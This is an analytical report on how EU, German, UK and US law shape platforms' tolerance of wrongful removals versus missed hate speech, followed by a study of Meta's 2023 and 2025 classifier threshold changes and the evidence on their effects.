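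The reporting template requires a platform to count the decisions it upheld, partly reversed and fully reversed in response to these complaints, and the new restrictions it imposed after a complaint.

### How strong are the DSA's incentives?

The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA, including the duties that protect speakers. It imposed the first fine, of €120 million, on X in December 2025. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the fine concerned X's misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The decision therefore does not indicate what error rate would break the law.

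Liability for individual posts creates a more direct incentive to remove them. Under Article 6, a platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows that a post is illegal and doesn't act quickly. It doesn't lose that protection by wrongly removing a lawful post, although the person who posted it can complain or sue. A cautious platform might therefore remove a doubtful post after someone reports it.

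Two other provisions reduce this pressure. A report counts as knowledge only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, which excludes many borderline posts. Article 8 prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. The DSA therefore doesn't require platforms to scan all posts with a hate speech classifier, though it regulates the classifiers they choose to use.

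### NetzDG and the fear of over-removal

NetzDG put more pressure on platforms to remove posts. Social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Posts counted as unlawful if they fell under existing crimes, such as incitement to hatred. Companies that systematically failed to comply faced fines of up to €50 million, but the law set no matching fine for removing lawful posts.

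The rule for setting thresholds shows why this worried defenders of free speech. Suppose a platform counts a wrong removal as 4 and a miss as 1, so it removes posts that are more than 80% likely to be unlawful. If the law adds an expected penalty of 3 to each miss, both errors count as 4 and the threshold falls to 50%. Adding the same penalty to wrong removals too would raise the threshold only to 64%. The expected penalty for a wrong removal would have to be 12 to bring the threshold back to 80%.

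NetzDG's fines targeted systematic failures, so the expected penalty for any one miss may have been very small. The authorities also rarely imposed large fines. In 2019 they fined Facebook €2 million for publishing incomplete figures about complaints.

In January 2018, days after the law took full effect, Twitter blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had parodied a far-right politician's post about Muslims. This gave critics an example of a false positive, but one case can't show whether such mistakes were common, or whether Twitter would have made this one without the law.

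Platforms didn't simply delete everything people reported. Tworek and Leerssen (2019), in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law*, collected the platforms' figures for the first half of 2018:

| | Items reported | Items removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |

These figures are good evidence against the most extreme prediction, but they don't rule out over-removal. If only 10% of the items reported to YouTube were unlawful, at least 63% of the items it removed were lawful, though some of these could still have broken YouTube's own rules. Facebook's low total is also hard to interpret, because its NetzDG form was difficult to find and most users reported posts through its ordinary system, which the table doesn't cover.

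A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, examined comments that had disappeared from selected Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. The centre's legal experts judged 87.5% to 99.7% of them lawful, depending on the country and platform, with the highest shares in Germany.

Much of that probably wasn't caused by NetzDG. The shares were also high in France and Sweden, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted each comment. Platforms may also ban insults and spam that are legal. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to compare the share of lawful posts removed before and after it came into force, in Germany and in similar countries. The removal figures don't allow that comparison, so the law may have caused some over-removal, but how much is unknown.

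Germany amended NetzDG in 2021 so that both people who wrote posts and people who reported them could have the platform reconsider its decision. The DSA, which replaced most of NetzDG in 2024, handles complaints similarly.

### When can a law require automatic filters?

The EU's Court of Justice addressed false positives most directly in a copyright case, *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19). Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes large platforms liable for unlicensed works that users upload unless the platforms make their best efforts to block works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the Court to strike down the parts of the article that in practice require filters, arguing that they violate freedom of expression.

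In April 2022 the Court agreed that platforms would often need automatic filters and that this restricted expression, but it upheld the rules because the directive contained safeguards. Platforms must not block lawful uploads, and users can complain and have a person review the decision. The Court added that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, and so could block lawful posts. The law also cannot require platforms to block content if they would first have to assess for themselves whether it is unlawful.

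The word "adequately" seems to allow some mistakes, since no real classifier can avoid ever blocking a lawful post, but the Court didn't say how many. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, had come closer to setting a limit. He argued that the false positive rate should be as low as possible, and that platforms shouldn't use a filter if current technology can't avoid a significant rate, but he didn't give a number for "significant".

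This reasoning would make it hard to justify a law that required platforms to filter out all illegal hate speech. A copyright filter can compare an upload with a file from the rights holder, but it still has trouble when a user quotes or parodies the work. Hate speech classifiers have the same difficulty, and for most posts they have no reference file. Because hate speech is so rare, even a fairly good classifier could block several harmless posts for each hateful one, and few judges would call that adequate.

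A narrower order could be lawful. In a 2019 case about insults to the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, the Court allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove copies of a post already found illegal, and equivalent posts that Facebook could identify without making its own assessment. A filter limited to these posts would make fewer mistakes, but it could still remove a post that repeated the insult to condemn it.

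Both rulings limit what governments can require. They don't directly set an error rate for filters that platforms adopt to enforce their own rules. Article 14 of the DSA applies to those filters instead.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to have proportionate systems for limiting how long the most serious illegal content stays up, and for swiftly removing illegal posts they know about. Both requirements cover posts that stir up racial or religious hatred. Platforms must also have "particular regard" to freedom of expression. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Because the duty to remove illegal posts is more specific than the duty to consider free speech, leaving up an illegal post probably creates more legal risk than removing a legal one.

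Platforms can meet their duties under the UK's Online Safety Act by following Ofcom's codes of practice. Paragraph 13 of Schedule 4 limits when a code can recommend "proactive technology", such as software that searches for illegal posts before anyone reports them. Ofcom must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is, and must be satisfied that using it is proportionate to the risk of harm. Ofcom can't recommend using it to analyse private messages. The paragraph lets Ofcom set principles to keep the technology accurate, but it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't rank false positives against false negatives.

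In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that certain platforms check whether suitable technology existed to address several harms, and use it if it did. Wired-Gov's *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime* (2025) lists new child sexual abuse material, content promoting suicide or self-harm, and fraud among these harms. The proposal also covered grooming, but not hate offences.

Under another proposal, which could have affected hate speech, platforms would have kept potentially illegal posts out of recommendations until a person or an automated system found them lawful. This would have reversed the usual default for recommendations by presuming suspicious posts illegal.

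Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on November 16, announced a narrower set of measures. It recommends that certain platforms use proactive technology to find new child sexual abuse images and use hash matching, which compares files with known examples, to find terrorism content. It also recommends removing illegal content from children's recommended feeds. The announcement doesn't include automated detection of hate speech, but Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology for a broader range of harms. The measures still have to go through Parliament.

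Ofcom also recommends sanctions for UK users who share illegal content. This makes false positives more harmful, because if a platform wrongly judges a post illegal, the user could lose access to their account as well as the post.

### Would vague criteria leave false positives unlimited?

Under European human rights law, a restriction on speech must have a sufficiently clear legal basis before a court asks whether it is proportionate. In SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), the lawyer Graham Smith argued that users should be able to predict with reasonable certainty whether a post is liable to removal, and that the criteria in Ofcom's 2025 proposals were too vague for that.

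Under the draft code, platforms would have to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". They would have to consider the risk of harm, what share of detected content was a false positive, and how well they could identify those mistakes. They wouldn't have to keep false positives below any particular level. Two platforms could consider all these factors for the thousand invented posts and choose different thresholds, such as 0.8, where 14% of flags would be wrong, and 0.3, where 59% would be.

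Ofcom acknowledged that its approach could lead to "significant variation in impact on users' freedom of expression between services". It defended giving platforms this flexibility, arguing that the right balance depends on the harm, the level of risk and the service. One platform might aim for high recall and have people check more of the results, while another might choose high precision to protect users' rights. A detection would only give a platform reason to suspect a post, which the platform would then have to review. If false positives stayed high, the platform could conclude that the technology didn't meet the criteria. Ofcom judged the interference with free speech proportionate overall, given the severity of the harms and these safeguards.

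Smith replied that nobody had said how high was too high. The draft also required human review of only an "appropriate proportion" of detected content, so a second automated system could apparently judge the rest. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* is slightly more specific. It says more human review is likely to be appropriate when a platform sets its matching tool to favour recall, but it still lets the platform choose the proportion.

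Smith is right that the 2025 criteria put no upper limit on false positives. Ofcom has a good reason not to require the same false positive rate everywhere, because the same rate gives very different precision on services with different amounts of illegal content. But Ofcom could still set a minimum precision for posts that software removes without human review, and each platform could adjust its threshold to meet that minimum.

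Even that wouldn't fully answer Smith's objection. A rule that 95% of automatic removals must be correct would help a court decide whether the system was proportionate, but users still couldn't tell whether their own posts would be wrongly removed. To predict what will be removed, users also need clear rules about what counts as hate speech.

### Numbers that aren't error rates

The UK has minimum accuracy standards for some detection technology, but not for hate speech detection. Ofcom can order a platform to use accredited tools against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA), and the government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) in September. Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), published in May, set a minimum score of 80 out of 100 for "performance metrics".

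The 80% minimum applied to the score for the developer's answers, not to the tool's accuracy. Assessors would give each answer five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one for evidence with notable limitations, and none for inadequate evidence. If there were five questions, a developer with four fives and a one would score 21 out of 25, or 84%. The developer had to test the false positive rate and show that the results made the tool suitable for use, but the draft didn't set a maximum rate. Ofcom also decided against mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

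For hate speech, Ofcom has obtained numerical commitments on review speed. In May 2026, X committed to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorism content in the UK within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within a fixed maximum time (Ofcom, 2026). In October, X submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles these reports (Ofcom, 2026). Faster reviews reduce the harm from hateful posts that reviewers correctly identify, but pressure to decide quickly could also cause more mistakes of both kinds, which the time targets alone wouldn't measure.

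### Why the United States is different

The First Amendment protects most hate speech from government punishment, with exceptions such as true threats and incitement to imminent violence. A law that fined platforms for missing hate speech in general would therefore almost certainly be unconstitutional. American courts have also long worried about penalties that encourage over-removal. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction under a law that punished sellers of obscene books even if they didn't know what the books contained. The Court reasoned that under such a law, sellers would stock only books they had inspected, which would keep lawful books from the public too.

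Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts and over decisions to remove them. States that want to penalise wrong removals also face a constitutional obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform exercises its right to free expression when it chooses which posts to show in a feed.

California passed a law requiring large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, but in 2024 a federal appeals court found that even these disclosure requirements probably violated the First Amendment. An American platform can therefore usually change how many false positives or false negatives it tolerates without asking a regulator or publishing the resulting error rates.

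## What error rates have platforms chosen, and what followed?

Platforms rarely disclose how many errors they will accept, but two of Meta's threshold changes have become public. In October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds in parts of the Middle East to catch more hate speech, accepting more false positives. In January 2025, it raised its thresholds, accepting more false negatives. Meta didn't publish error rates for hate speech either time, so the evidence is limited to removal counts, averages across all of its rules, and outside studies.

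### Lower thresholds in October 2023

According to a letter from the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024), a US senator, Meta generally hides a comment as hateful only if its software calculates at least an 80% chance that the comment breaks the rules. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% in parts of the Middle East, and then to 25% for Palestinians. The Wall Street Journal first reported the changes, and Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* summarises its report.

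If the scores were calibrated, the cost formula turns each threshold into a judgment about the two errors:

| Certainty required | Implied cost of wrongly hiding a comment : cost of a miss |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4:1 |
| 40% | 2:3 |
| 25% | 1:3 |

Meta would have gone from treating a miss as a quarter as bad as a wrongly hidden comment to treating it as three times as bad, a twelvefold increase. Only the last cut affected Palestinian comments that scored between 25% and 40%, and 60% to 75% of those comments would have been harmless.

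The scores may well not have been calibrated, however, partly because a sudden surge in hate speech makes a comment with a given score more likely to be hateful. If the odds that a comment was hateful rose sixfold, a comment that scored 0.4 would have had an 80% chance of being hateful. After a twelvefold rise, so would a comment that scored 0.25. Meta could then have cut its thresholds without changing its view of which error was worse. Ynetnews reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments but doesn't make clear whether hateful ones increased faster than the rest, as they must have for the odds to rise.

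The war probably also changed harmless comments, since people grieving or sharing news would have written more about killing and terrorism, which could have raised those comments' scores. Meta's software also had trouble with Hebrew and the Palestinian dialect of Arabic, so the same score may have meant different things in different places.

A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more of the comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to match its results in other regions. Suppose two regions produce the same number of comments, of which 100 break the rules in the first region and 300 in the second. If the software catches half of the violations in the first region, 50 stay visible. To leave only 50 visible in the second, it has to catch 250, which takes a lower threshold. Readers in both regions then see the same number of hateful comments,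 but a harmless comment is more likely to be hidden in the second region because other people there break the rules more often.

The decision angered Muslim employees at Meta. "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment," one wrote on an internal forum. The difference in treatment was larger than the two thresholds suggest. Warren's letter cites the Journal's report that Meta wasn't using its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on Instagram, because it didn't work well enough. An earlier review by the consultancy BSR had found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user in May 2021.

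A low threshold is easier to defend when the sanction is fairly mild, such as hiding a comment. Meta said publicly that it was making potentially offensive comments less visible and lowering the threshold at which its software stopped recommending posts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta Removes 795,000 Posts After EU Rebuke on Hamas Content*. But Meta later told the Oversight Board that it had also lowered its thresholds for removing posts.

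### What the Oversight Board found

In December 2023 the Oversight Board ruled on two videos from the conflict in Israel and Gaza. According to its summary, Meta had lowered the removal thresholds for four policies: hate speech, violence and incitement, bullying and harassment, and violent and graphic content. Meta said the change covered content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Board didn't give the thresholds or say whether they differed between Israelis and Palestinians. It accepted that the change made misses less likely and wrongful removals more likely.

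The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) decision concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed the video as graphic content, not hate speech, and rejected the user's appeal, without human review either time. Meta later said it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited, and restored it with a warning screen.

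The Board thought the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake. But Meta's software rejected the appeal because its classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so Meta might have removed the video at its usual threshold too. The case is better evidence against using the same software for both the removal and the appeal than against lowering the threshold.

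The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023) decision is even less informative about thresholds. Meta removed a Facebook video of a woman pleading with her kidnappers under its terrorism policy, which banned footage of visible victims at the moment of an attack, even if the user was condemning the attack. The company had put a copy of the video in a bank of known material and removed matches automatically. The removal followed the policy at the time, and the Board criticized Meta for taking too long to make an exception.

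The Board agreed that a platform can temporarily put safety first in a crisis, but held that safety concerns don't justify "erring on the side of removing graphic content" that raises awareness of possible war crimes or condemns them. It didn't say the same of hate speech. Meta had tried to limit the harm from mistaken removals by not giving users "strikes", which can lead to a suspension, when it removed videos that matched its bank. The Board welcomed this but didn't think it was enough, because people still couldn't share the videos. By December 11, more than two months after the attack, Meta hadn't restored its old thresholds.

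The number of harmless posts affected by the lower thresholds is unknown. Meta told Warren that it "removed or marked as disturbing" more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack, but it didn't break the total down by language or estimate how many of these decisions were wrong. Human Rights Watch (2023) documented over 1,050 removals and other restrictions of content posted by Palestinians and their supporters in October and November. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, analysed 3,520 cases that users submitted between 2021 and 2025. Collections of disputed posts like these can't be used to calculate an error rate.

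In a follow-up letter, Warren asked Meta to list every such regional threshold change in the previous five years, including its location, dates, language, level, reason, and the number of posts it affected.

### Higher thresholds in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would make its filters "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). The filters would look only for illegal and high-severity violations. For less serious ones, Meta would wait for somebody to report a post. In the same announcement, Zuckerberg called the change a trade-off, saying Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts.

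Zuckerberg stated the direction of the trade-off but not its size. Meta didn't publish the old or new thresholds, so nobody outside the company can calculate the relative weight they imply for false positives and false negatives. Meta also made an exception for teenagers, for whom it continued to look for bullying and other less severe content and hide it without waiting for a report.

Meta made two other changes at the same time, which complicate any comparison of before and after. It dropped some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, so some posts that had counted as hateful no longer did, and this changed what counted as an error. It also began recommending more political content, which changed who saw and commented on political posts.

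Meta has since published these figures on its mistakes:

| Period | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals possibly wrong | All policies, excluding large spam attacks |
| First quarter of 2025 | Mistakes down by half since the previous quarter | United States |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Mistakes down by more than 75% on a weekly basis | United States |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | Worldwide, all policies |
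| End of June 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Worldwide, all policies |

The first two rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the third from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) and the last from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). None of them is specific to hate speech, and we can learn almost nothing about it from the precision figures. Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. At a precision just above 90%, that implies at least 365 million removals. Facebook had taken action on only 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after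 policy changes* (2025). If the number was similar in the third quarter, hateful conduct made up less than 1% of removals. Facebook's overall precision would then have been less than one percentage point lower if all the hateful conduct removals were wrong than if they were all right.

The overall figure mostly reflects spam, which Facebook removes by the hundreds of millions. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges that overall precision should not be applied to a smaller category such as violence and incitement. To count wrong removals, Meta measures precision for each type of violation, or for a broader category when a type has too few samples. It may therefore have a precision figure for hate speech, but the hateful conduct page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists only prevalence, removals and other actions, the share found before users reported it, appeals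 and restored content.

### Fewer removals or better decisions?

Meta can reduce the number of wrong removals by making more accurate decisions or by removing less content with the same accuracy. It reported doing some of both. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers additional signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

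Meta hasn't published enough to separate the two effects exactly. It gave the fall in mistakes for the United States and precision for the whole world, and it left large spam attacks out of the December 2024 estimate. Some assumptions still help to narrow the answer. This table shows how far American removals must have fallen to produce 75% fewer mistakes:

| Share of removals wrong in late 2024 | Share wrong by mid-2025 | Fall in removals needed |
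|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 75% |
| 15% | 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | None |

In the first row, fewer removals explain the whole fall. In the third, the error share and the number of removals both halved, so each explains half of the fall. Better precision could explain all of it only if precision in the United States had reached about 95%, well above the worldwide figures Meta published a quarter later. Fewer removals therefore probably account for at least half of the fall.

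The removal counts are consistent with this. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports, citing Meta's data, that automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. If precision stayed the same, a drop of that size would by itself halve the number of mistaken removals. User reports, which Meta expected to rely on more, rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

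There is no way to tell how much of the fall in hateful conduct removals came from making fewer mistakes, how much from missing posts that still break the rules, and how much from the new rules allowing more posts. Meta also reported restoring fewer posts after appeal across a range of policies, but that doesn't settle the question, because fewer removals lead to fewer appeals.

Raising a classifier's threshold can improve its precision while causing it to miss more hate speech, as in the example of the thousand invented posts, so higher precision doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier. Meta's published improvement could have come about this way, and only recall figures from before and after the change would show whether it did.

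Later gains are somewhat better evidence of improved decisions. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from just under 13% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 8% by mid-2026. With the same number of removals, that would mean nearly 40% fewer mistakes. On Facebook the share hardly changed. A shift towards content that is easy to identify, such as repetitive spam, could also lower the share of wrong removals. Progress wasn't steady either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025.

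### Did more hate speech get through?

Meta says hate speech did not become more prevalent after the change. The company estimates prevalence as the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, and since the change it has reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation. It lists the exceptions each time, and hateful conduct has never been one of them. Ynetnews reports that a Meta spokesperson told WIRED in June 2026 that the prevalence of hate speech had been stable throughout 2025.

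This is evidence against a large increase in how often the average user sees posts that Meta still prohibits, but it doesn't cover posts that Meta no longer prohibits. If attacks on immigrants that only the old rules banned became more common, measured prevalence wouldn't rise. The figure also averages over everyone's views, so a group that makes up a small share of the audience could see much more hate speech without noticeably changing it. The way Meta measures prevalence also sometimes changes between reports. Meta attributed several increases in late 2025 largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected the labels, and it has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence.

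Violent and graphic content did become more prevalent on Facebook, according to Meta's own data. It rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, and was 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed the increases in early 2025 at least partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and the most recent one to real-world events. One therefore couldn't have assumed that the prevalence of hateful conduct would stay stable, though hate speech is a different kind of content and Meta may have caught less of it automatically to begin with.

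The most alarming prediction doesn't seem to have come true either. NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says* reports that, after the announcement, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that 277 million more harmful posts a year could appear on the two platforms. The fall in automatic removals that Ynetnews describes works out at about 36 million a year. Even if all those removals would have been correct, that is about an eighth of the forecast, though the two figures may not cover the same policies.

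### Comments to members of Congress

The largest outside study is *Safety Off*, which the same group published on June 9, 2026. According to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026), researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments from the six months before and the six months after Meta's change. The comments were on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most followers.

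*Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to identify comments that probably broke Meta's rules. It applied Meta's current rules to both periods, which makes the periods comparable but leaves out any increase in comments that only the old rules prohibited.

The headlines said that threats and hate speech had quadrupled. The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the rates increased much less:

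| | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

The rates of hateful conduct and violent threats each rose by about 70%, and the rate of bullying didn't change. The counts may matter more to the politicians, since an increase in polite comments does little to protect someone who receives four times as many threats. But the rates are more informative for judging Meta's moderation.

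The researchers checked the models' answers by hand and reported an accuracy of about 79%. This probably means that people agreed with about 79% of the flags. It can hardly be the share of all comments classified correctly, because the models would then have made some 1.6 million mistakes, and they flagged only about 100,000 comments in total. The true increase in the rate of hate speech would be larger than 70% if the models wrongly flagged the same share of harmless comments in both periods, but smaller if political arguments grew angrier and the models mistook more of them for hate.

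Even an accurately measured increase wouldn't show that weaker moderation caused it. The study counts comments that stayed up, which depends on both how many comments people posted and how many Meta removed. If Meta had gone from removing half of all hateful comments to removing 15%, the rate would have risen by 70% with no change in what people wrote. It would also have risen by 70% if Meta had kept removing half but people had written 70% more hateful comments relative to the total.

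People's behaviour probably changed. A new president took office in January 2025. Meta also started recommending more political posts, which probably brought in readers who disliked the politicians they were commenting on. The Center blames the combination of greater exposure and weaker enforcement. Meta is responsible for both, but only the weaker enforcement is a change in its error tolerance. The timing of the data collection could also matter. If the researchers collected all the comments at once, Meta and the commenters had more time to delete the older ones, which would make the first period look cleaner than it was.

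The unchanged rate of bullying also suggests that Meta's cutback in automated searches wasn't the only cause. The cutback covered all three kinds of abuse, so bullying should probably have become more common too, unless Meta's software had never caught much of it. But threats increased against members of both parties, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), so anger at the party in power can't easily explain the whole rise.

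A smaller study has the same weakness. ADL (2025), which campaigns against antisemitism, examined comments to the 30 Jewish members of Congress with Facebook accounts. The Jerusalem Post reports that antisemitic comments rose from an average of 6.5 a day before February 4, 2025, to nearly 30 a day afterwards. But the total number of comments per day also appeared to rise sharply, so the reported fivefold increase overstates any change in the share of comments that were antisemitic.

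Meta questioned the conclusions of *Safety Off* and said it would have to review the research in detail. Ynetnews reports that many of the comments the study quoted disappeared shortly before publication. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules, so they would have been false negatives by its own standard. These comments can't show whether false negatives had become more common.

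Meta's stable prevalence and the Center's 70% increase can both be right, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Meta probably now misses more hate speech in comments like these, since it removes far less and said it would catch less, but the size of the effect is unknown. To isolate it, researchers would have had to collect comments within minutes of posting, before and after January 2025, and check how many Meta later removed. Meta could have done this from its own records, but it told the Oversight Board in 2023 that it keeps rule-breaking content for one year, so it may no longer have the comments it removed before the change.
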